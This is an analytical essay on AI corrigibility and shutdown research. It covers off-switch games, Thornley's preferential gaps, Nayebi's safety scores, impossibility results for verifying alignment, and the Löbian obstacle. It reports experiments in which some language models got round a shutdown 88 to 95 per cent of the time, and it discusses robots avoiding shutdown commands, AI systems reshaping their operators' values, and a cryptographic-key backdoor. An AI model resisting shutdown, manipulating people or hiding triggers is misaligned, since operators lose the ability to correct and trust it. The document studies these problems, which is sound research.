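*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) models this worry with small games. In one, a safe action is worth 1 to the human and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. There is a one in ten chance that a programming error has flipped a sign, making the robot believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 for either value of θ, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human tells it.

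There is a 5 per cent chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the human loses 50. This contributes −2.5 to her expected result, and all the other cases together can contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so she loses on average whatever instructions she gives. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot has no reason to.

Hard-coding the shutdown command helps. The human orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it ignores her. This gives her 1 when the robot works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will take a route that avoids the places where the command works if it can, and then she loses again.

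Carey concludes that the switch should need as few parts as possible to be correct. Ideally, a small module that engineers can verify would override the robot's actions, and the robot would have no incentive to remove the module even if the rest of the robot's code contained serious errors. Soares and colleagues had left open the problem of how to remove that incentive.

### When each side sees something different

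The off-switch game is the simplest of a family of models called assistance games, in which a person and an AI system share one payoff but the system doesn't know exactly what the person prefers. The game can last many steps, and each side may see things the other can't. The system can therefore ask questions, learn from what the person does and act on what it has learned, all under a single policy.

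In these richer games, the AI may not defer even when the person is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting some files. Only the human knows whether her computer's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or new kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

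| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best assistant for her therefore acts without asking her half the time.

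If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove in general that the assistant can always defer if it can pass on everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the human more information or allowing limited communication makes the best assistant defer less. This matters most for AI systems that know far more than their operators, because they could rarely tell them all of it. These are also the systems that people most want to be able to stop.

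### No preference about how long to run

Thornley states the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a theorem of Thornley's about an agent that can make a press more likely, make it less likely, or leave the button alone. The theorem assumes some conditions familiar from coherence theorems, such as transitive preferences, and also that the agent cares about what results from tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a press.

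To avoid both, the agent must have no preference between a run that ends early and one that continues. But if it were indifferent between every short run and every long one, it would have no reason to collect any coins. A long run that collects two coins and a long run that collects five would each be as good as the same short run, so two coins would be as good as five.

Thornley therefore proposes a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. The agent prefers five coins to two when the runs are equally long, but it has no preference between runs of different lengths, even if it would collect a few more coins in one of them. It can then do its task well without having a reason to give anything up for a longer run.

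Thornley and colleagues tried this on small simulated agents that collect coins on a grid and can press a button to delay the end of a run. The reward depends on the share of coins the agent collects out of those available for the run length it chose, and it shrinks when the agent repeats a length over a series of runs. Suppose there are two runs, the full reward for each is 1, and repeating a length halves the reward. An agent that always chooses the short run gets at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. An agent that picks between two lengths at random can average 1.75, because it gets 2 when the lengths differ and 1.5 when they match, each half the time. The trained agents learned to choose lengths roughly at random while collecting coins effectively within each run.

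The experiment shows that a simple reward can produce the intended pattern on a small grid. But an agent that only wanted to avoid the penalty for repeats would also choose at random, so the behaviour alone doesn't establish that the agent lacks a preference. Thorstad objects that methods designed to solve the shutdown problem reduce performance, an effect known as a safety tax. This could happen with a robot that doesn't care how long it runs, because it has no reason to take a slower route to avoid a fall that would merely end its run.

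Thorstad also questions how far the theorem shows that resistance is likely. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner asks. Its preference seems to depend on whether it has been asked. An AI system's preferences could depend on requests in the same way, or it could object to tampering as such, which the theorem assumes it doesn't. However, a dog that always obeys "drop it" may still learn to eat things where its owner can't see. Obeying a request and not trying to prevent the request are separate properties, and operators need both.

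Experiments on language models have had mixed results. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. Telling them to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining exactly how to comply.

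Thorstad takes these shutdown results as weak evidence for catastrophic risk, since the test involved one harmless task and the problem persisted mainly in one model. The results are also weak evidence for deference, because a model that allows a shutdown only when the wording is clear enough may not have a stable disposition to defer.

### Making deference the goal

Max Harms of MIRI wants corrigibility to be the system's only ultimate goal. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) describe a system whose overriding objective is to empower its operators to understand, guide and correct it. It would protect itself only so that it could keep serving them, and would stop protecting itself as soon as they told it to shut down. Potham and Harms suggest that a nearly corrigible system would try to become more so, which resembles Christiano's basin of attraction. They differ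 from Christiano in expecting helpfulness to follow from corrigibility, rather than corrigibility from wanting to help.

Their examples show how much deference differs from kindness. A system that finds the refrigerator open may close it and tell its operator, because she can warm the food later but can't reverse spoilage. If she tells it to throw out everything in the pantry and it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank, it fails because it pursued something other than her control. It also fails if it refuses her request to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust.

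To guard against misuse by operators, Potham and Harms call for operator training and certification, legal liability, and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the operator commands. Those limits are difficult to reconcile with a system that has only one overriding goal, unless they are imposed from outside. The paper proposes tests on models from 7 billion to over 70 billion parameters, but it contains no proofs or experimental results, and the basin of attraction remains a hypothesis.

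Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does offer proofs. The system there adds up five scores, with weights chosen so that the safety scores take priority over the task:

1. It waits for approval before acting.
2. It keeps its off switch working.
3. It says only true things.
4. It avoids effects that close off future options.
5. It does its task well.

Suppose a robot's total score is its task score, which lies between −10 and 10, plus 100 times a deference score, which is +1 if it waits for approval and −1 if it acts without approval. Acting without approval then loses 200 points and can improve the task score by at most 20. The robot therefore waits even if it is certain that it is right and the operator is wrong, whereas the robot in the off-switch game would not. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that a robot following the best policy always waits,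 leaves the switch working and tells no lies. If the scores are learned, the probability of failure is at most proportional to the error in them, provided that error is small in every possible situation.

The theorem for many decisions is much weaker. Let γ be the weight the robot gives to a reward one step ahead compared with the same reward now. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest score possible in one step. The smallest margin is at most the weight of the fourth score, and M is more than four times that weight, because the first three weights are larger. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. A robot that discounts the future this steeply hardly plans ahead. The bound on failure also grows quickly with the number of steps. With γ = 0.1, it is about 1.1 billion times as large for ten steps as for one, so it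 is useful only if the learned scores are almost perfect.

Nayebi proves that a corrigible system can still be harmful on balance and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. To prove that a system benefits its operator in the single-decision case, Nayebi assumes that the operator switches it off whenever that is the better choice given what she knows, and that switching it off is not harmful on average.

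### The words that still need definitions

Nayebi's truthfulness requirement demands only that every sentence the robot says be literally true. Suppose the heap of papers contains forty old newspapers and a passport. The robot asks whether it may throw out the heap, adding that most of it is old newspapers, and the operator agrees. The robot waited for approval and didn't lie, but the operator didn't give informed consent. The low-impact score might catch this if someone thought to include passports among the things it protects.

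To rule out such requests in general, the robot's makers would have to say which facts an operator needs to hear. She can't hear them all, and which ones matter depends on what she cares about. They could instead require that she would have agreed to the plan if she had understood it. But then they would have to separate her wishes from her mistakes, which they can't do by observing her behaviour alone.

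"Manipulation" is no easier to define, because good advice and flattery both change people's minds. A rule against every influence on the operators would forbid the robot to answer questions, while a list of forbidden tricks would still allow any trick not on it. Soares and Fallenstein saw the same weakness in penalties for deception.

Deference also requires the robot to identify its operators and handle conflicts between them. It shouldn't obey a burglar who has picked up its remote control, and two people who share a house may give it opposite orders. Potham and Harms leave teams of operators to later research.

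So deference still has to be specified, but specifying it is probably a smaller problem than specifying values. A few concepts are easier to work on than everything people value, and the operators can correct a poor definition as long as the robot hasn't used a gap in it to stop them. How exact the definitions must be depends on whether the robot is looking for such gaps. A rough definition of manipulation may be enough if the robot wants to be correctable, but even a careful one may fail if it wants something else and only obeys a rule against manipulation. To know which kind of robot they have, the operators again need to know its goal.

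### Helpers that change what people want

A system that sincerely serves its operators' intentions might still leave them with less control over their lives. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that intent alignment leads to this loss. By agency they mean people's power to shape their own future, including which goals they pursue. Most accounts of alignment treat human intentions as fixed independently of the AI system, but people form their intentions partly in response to the systems they use. A system tasked with satisfying intentions it can also influence could succeed by making them simpler and easier to satisfy.

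Suppose the cleaning robot also plans its operators' evenings. It suggests things they usually enjoy, and they usually accept. Each acceptance makes the next suggestion more predictable. After some years, the operators do only a few things, all of which they say they want to do. Mitelut and colleagues point out that feeling in control is a poor guide to being in control, and argue that evolution has given people no protection against losing control while still feeling they have it.

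In simple simulations, an AI system could reportedly change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. A weak influence can do this by being consistent. Suppose other influences push a person's tastes one unit at a time in random directions, while the AI system pushes them a hundredth of a unit at a time, always in the same direction. After 10,000 pushes of each kind, the random pushes have typically moved the person about 100 units, and the AI system's pushes have also moved them 100 units. After a million of each, the random pushes have typically moved them about 1,000 units and the AI system's pushes 10,000.

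An obvious reply is that people intend to keep control of their lives, so a system that erodes that control isn't aligned with their intentions. Christiano's version of corrigibility depends on such a wish. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that preserving agency has to be a separate, primary objective, because an implicit wish can change along with all the others. This is a fair point about systems that serve whatever people want at the moment. It is weaker against a system that predicts how its operators will change and checks whether they would object now.

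The incentive also depends on which wishes count. A robot that scores itself on how satisfied its operators will be next year can raise its score by changing them. Kosoy's protocol avoids this by relying on earlier wishes, but it may then hold people to views they have since abandoned for good reasons. The claim that intent-aligned systems must converge on a loss of human agency is therefore too strong, but the danger is real for systems trained on continuing approval.

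Mitelut and colleagues propose hard limits on how much an AI system may influence people's values, and want AI systems to increasingly judge for themselves the long-term effects on human agency. That would require a definition of agency that a machine could apply, and they say researchers have not yet settled how much control people have over their actions even without AI. It would also let a system protect its operators' power to choose by overruling what they say they want, which a system built purely to defer could not do.

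## Whether a proof can reach an actual trained system

Even if researchers agreed on an exact definition of deference or helpful intent, the robot's makers would still have to prove that their robot fits it. The network that controls the robot was produced by training, and nobody designed it to be easy to reason about. Several recent papers conclude that no general method could supply such proofs. Most of these papers rely on a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

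### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, where behaviour means what the program outputs for each possible input. Every such property is undecidable, which means that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

The proof builds on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Anyone with a perfect checker for the property "never sweeps dust under the rug" could use it to solve Turing's problem.

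1. Choose any program A. Write a robot program that runs A while the robot stands still, and that sweeps dust under the rug if A ever stops.

2. This robot will sweep dust under the rug if A stops, and never will if A runs forever.

3. Give the robot program to the checker. The answer reveals whether A stops.

Since no procedure can reveal this for every A, the perfect checker can't exist. A similar argument works for any other property of behaviour.

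The theorem shows only that no single method gives the right answer for every program. Particular programs can still have simple proofs. For example, a robot whose program contains no command for lifting the rug will never sweep dust under it. A checker can also avoid mistakes by sometimes answering "don't know", and the theorem doesn't show how often it would need to do that for the programs people build.

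Rice's theorem also doesn't cover facts about how a program is built, such as whether its description has at most 100 states (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). A noughts-and-crosses program that searches for good moves can play exactly like one that looks them up, although only the first seems to be trying to win. If trying to help likewise depends on how a system chooses its actions, and not just on which actions it chooses, the theorem doesn't make it undecidable. But inspectors would still have to know which inner workings to look for.

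### Claims that no certificate is possible

Gumbau Mezquita's paper is one of several preprints from 2025 and 2026, released without peer review, that apply results of this kind to AI safety. In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) consider agents in which a language model requests programs and a computer runs them. They imagine an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. Anyone who could predict for every input whether this agent will turn dangerous could also solve Turing's problem. They also show that for any proposed predictor, there is an agent that consults the predictor about itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

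Both agents were designed only to defeat prediction. A time limit on the harmless program would make the first agent predictable. A computer that ran only a short list of approved programs would never run the dangerous program, though it would also block many useful ones.

Franco and Gershenson accept that safety becomes decidable once memory and running time have limits.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But such a system can still be predictable in some respects. For example, a robot that could run any program would still move slowly if a device limited the speed of its wheels.

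Gumbau Mezquita anticipates the objection that real computers are finite and answers it with a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. The theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every property expressible in a standard logical language, whether it holds in all finite configurations. But a robot's makers need to know about only one configuration, and an exhaustive search could in principle settle that, as Gumbau Mezquita agrees. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a self-modifying system might turn into any other configuration, but this would require unlimited hardware, because a computer with fixed memory has only finitely many configurations.

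Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verification method can be sound (never certifying a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast at the same time. Part of the argument uses a system that outputs 1 when its input is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a verifier that tries a finite set of other inputs can't tell them apart. A verifier that reads the threshold in the system's settings can. This part of the argument therefore limits testing, but not proofs that start from a network's settings.

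A certificate also doesn't need a complete method. If a sound method wrongly rejects nine safe designs out of ten, the robot's makers can build the tenth. Agarwal agrees that any two of the three virtues are possible together.

Großmann (2026) collects such results in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* without adding proofs, and acknowledges that they concern worst cases. Großmann's broader objection is that even well-aligned systems can cause harm together. Suppose one robot opens the garden door but never touches the cat, while another herds the cat between rooms but never opens doors. Together they could let the cat out, though neither could alone. Franco and Gershenson likewise conclude that proofs about separate agents are not enough to prove something about the group, so a certificate would have to cover all the systems that interact.

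### Finite but too large to check

Agarwal concedes that Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to today's language models, because they have a fixed context window and finite numerical precision. The obstacle for these models is the time verification takes.

Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. If we know which units are passing on their input, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 20 such units can be active or inactive in up to about a million combinations, and 300 units in up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that an efficient method that worked for all of them would also efficiently solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

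Yao (2025) proves a closely related result in *The Alignment Trap*. For any logical formula with yes-or-no variables, we can define a system that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. Proving that the system is safe on every input then requires proving that the formula is always true, and nobody knows an efficient way to decide that for every formula.

Yao extends this result to systems that may make some errors, but the proof requires the permitted error rate to be below 2⁻ᵐ, which permits no errors because there are only 2ᵐ inputs. With a looser limit, random tests are useful. If a system acts badly on at least one input in 1,000, then 4,603 random tests have a 99 per cent chance of exposing it, provided it doesn't behave differently under test. For very dangerous systems, Yao wants a limit of one in a billion, which would take about 4.6 billion tests.

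Yao also claims that safe networks have "measure zero", which would mean that randomly chosen settings have no chance of being safe. The proof fails because it shows only that a small change in the settings can reduce a network's safety margin. If the margin is larger than necessary, a small enough change leaves it adequate. For example, if a single setting determines a robot's top speed, and any speed up to 1 metre per second is safe, then a whole range of settings is safe. In Yao's simulation of 50,000 random policies, 0.372 per cent met the safety limit, which is a small share but well above zero.

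Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable system will seek out the rare situations in which its safeguards fail. This is a good reason to demand safety on every input. But the complexity results concern a different worst case, a system that is unusually hard to verify, and they don't show that a particular robot is one. Someone could build such a system deliberately, though. Yao describes one whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key, so that finding the behaviour is as hard as breaking the cryptography.

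Nayebi suggests checking only a limited number of future steps, and claims that a randomised procedure could then efficiently decide whether a system has any chance of breaking the rules of corrigibility. Yao's construction casts serious doubt on this claim. If the environment gives the formula-based system a random input, the chance of a violation is zero only when the formula is always true. An efficient procedure would therefore solve a problem that most complexity theorists believe has no efficient solution. Sampling can distinguish a zero chance of violation from a fairly large one, but not from a tiny one.

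The problem is harder still for other models. Franco and Gershenson classify it as PSPACE-complete for agents with limited memory and time, which experts believe is harder than NP-complete. Großmann cites a 2026 result that verifying simple properties of an idealised kind of transformer, the design behind language models, is EXPSPACE-complete. This result rules out an efficient general method without relying on any unproved assumption about complexity.

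Verifiers can still check some networks quickly by using a method that is sound but incomplete, meaning that it never certifies an unsafe network but may fail to certify a safe one. Suppose two units both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0. A method that tracks only the range of each unit will give a range of −1 to 1 for the result, because it doesn't track the fact that the two outputs are always equal. If safety requires a result between −0.5 and 0.5, the method won't certify this network, even though it is safe.

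### Building systems that are easier to prove things about

In a peer-reviewed article, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem and conclude that people should stop trying to verify arbitrary systems. They propose instead building systems from components with a proven property, combined only in ways that preserve it. They also want every system to stop after a limited number of steps. A language model finishes each calculation, but an agent that calls the model in a loop might never finish, so they would add a counter that forces it to stop.

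A program that always stops can still be impossible to check. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program A for n steps, and misbehaves if A has finished by then. It stops on every input, but finding out whether it ever misbehaves means finding out whether A ever finishes, which is Turing's problem. The inputs must also have a limited length, as they do in Melo and colleagues' neural network example. An input of L bits then has 2ᴸ possible values, and a computer could in principle try them all. Melo and colleagues suggest keeping the number of possibilities nearer 2⁸⁰ than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ checks would take a computer about 38 million years at a billion checks a second.

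Their more practical proposal is a filter, in which a judge program checks each output before the system acts on it. If the judge rejects an output, the system uses a default that the judge accepts. This guarantees that every output meets the judge's standard, regardless of the network's goals, as long as the network and the judge always finish running and nothing bypasses the filter. A judge that enforces a speed limit is easy to write, but one that checks for helpfulness would have to contain a definition of what the operators want. Melo and colleagues set that problem aside, and acknowledge that making alignment decidable doesn't make a system aligned.

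They also suggest lowering a system's utility the longer it runs. This gives a system that maximises that utility a reason to stop, but training may have produced a system with some other goal. A counter that the system can't alter doesn't depend on what goal the system has.

Even a correct proof helps only where its assumptions hold. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes machine-checked certificates for parts of a system built around a language model. One certificate concerns how edits to a text affect the numbers that represent it. Its main condition held for 98 to 100 per cent of long paragraphs but only 20 to 30 per cent of short adversarial queries.

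### Explanations that fall short of proof

ARC, which posed the problem of the diamond in the vault, is looking for something weaker than proof, which would work on networks that weren't designed for verification. Research on very small networks shows why proof is so demanding. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of 151 tiny transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs required a better understanding of how the networks worked. A major difficulty was that the networks made many small errors with no apparent pattern. If a calculation contains 100 errors of size 0.01, a proof has to allow for a total error of 1 unless it shows that some of them cancel. If their signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 0.1.

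Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu of ARC proposed in 2022 that an explanation could assume quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Suppose a robot hides dust only when two units in its network are active together, and each is active in 1 per cent of rooms. From those figures alone, one can prove only that the robot hides dust in between 0 and 1 per cent of rooms. A heuristic explanation would treat the units as unrelated, which gives an estimate of 0.01 per cent. If an inspector noticed that both units respond to rugs, the estimate would rise.

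Such an explanation could estimate the risk of an event too rare to appear in tests. It could also provide the alarm that ARC wants for the vault. But unlike a proof, the estimate can be wrong if the search misses a connection, and an inspector might miss the connection that produces a hidden trigger.

ARC also needs short explanations to exist. Neyman proposed a test of this in 2025, using random reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into another of the same length without losing information. In a 30-bit circuit, about 1,024 of the 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros should by chance produce outputs that also end in ten zeros. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if none did. Neyman conjectured that every circuit with this property has a short explanation that a computer can check efficiently, and that hardly any random circuit has an explanation that passes the same check.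 If the conjecture is false, some striking facts about networks may have no explanation for inspectors to find.

The experimental results are modest. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared ways to estimate how likely small language models were to produce very rare outputs. Methods that searched for inputs likely to cause the output did better than one that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, though both approaches beat ordinary sampling. In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete aim of estimating a network's average behaviour from its parameters more accurately than random sampling could with the same amount of computing. In January 2026 it published trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each as test cases, because even networks that small can be hard to explain fully.

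### When a certified system builds another

A certificate for a robot may not apply after the robot rewrites its own program. Gumbau Mezquita claims that no procedure can determine in advance whether a safe system will remain safe after its next change, unless its behaviour has stopped changing. The argument applies Rice's theorem to the property of having the same safety status before and after the change.

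The paper's example exposes a gap in this argument. A program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the change makes it answer only the input 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now can correctly predict that it will be unsafe after the change. The only undecidable question is whether the program was safe to begin with, and the certificate has already settled that.

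The claim is true for some other changes. Suppose the new version answers nothing until it finds an input to which the old version answers 0. Even if the old version answers every input, no procedure can always tell whether this search will end. But if each new version adds 1 to every answer the previous version gives, the behaviour keeps changing and every version remains safe. How long a certificate lasts therefore depends on what changes the system can make, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting those changes can avoid the theorem.

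A different problem arises when the system itself has to decide whether to trust a successor. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a robot takes an action only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule, with proofs in the same T. Let S(b) be the statement that action b is safe.

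1. The successor will do b only if T proves S(b).

2. The robot can't foresee all the successor's actions, so it wants to argue that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. For this it must prove in T, for every b, that if T proves S(b), then S(b) is true.

3. By Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble in the $5 and $10 puzzle, T can prove this only if it can prove S(b) itself.

4. T would therefore have to prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If T proves only true statements, the robot can't complete the argument.

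The robot can't approve the successor on these grounds, even though the two reason in exactly the same way. It could approve one that uses a weaker system. For example, if the robot adds to T the assumption that everything T proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses T alone. That successor's own successor would have to use an even weaker system. A robot that starts with ten such assumptions, each about the next weaker system, can use them to approve only ten successors in a row.

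Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but considered these only a partial answer and left open how an agent that relies on probabilities should judge its successors. Logical induction, a method Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, made progress on how such an agent could trust a successor's beliefs. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Roughly, given the information that its later probability for a statement will be above 90 per cent, its current probability for that statement will be at least about 90 per cent. This allows a reasoner to trust its later conclusions without proving that they are all true. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, the method is far too slow to use, and a successor with trustworthy beliefs may still have the wrong goals.

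Nayebi avoids part of the problem by requiring every new agent to inherit the same safety scores. This helps when the successor is close to a copy, but the scores may not carry over to a design that represents the world differently. Nayebi also warns that adversaries could overwrite the scores.

The obstacle arises because the robot relies on its successor's reasoning, so a designer can avoid it by basing safety on something simpler, such as a speed limiter that no version of the robot can alter. Alternatively, the robot could supply a proof with each proposed change for a small, fixed program to check. The checker doesn't have to be as capable as the robot, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Gumbau Mezquita points out that the robot must wait for the result before adopting the change, since otherwise it would be running an uncertified version. It would also have to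 give up any improvement it couldn't prove safe, even a harmless one.
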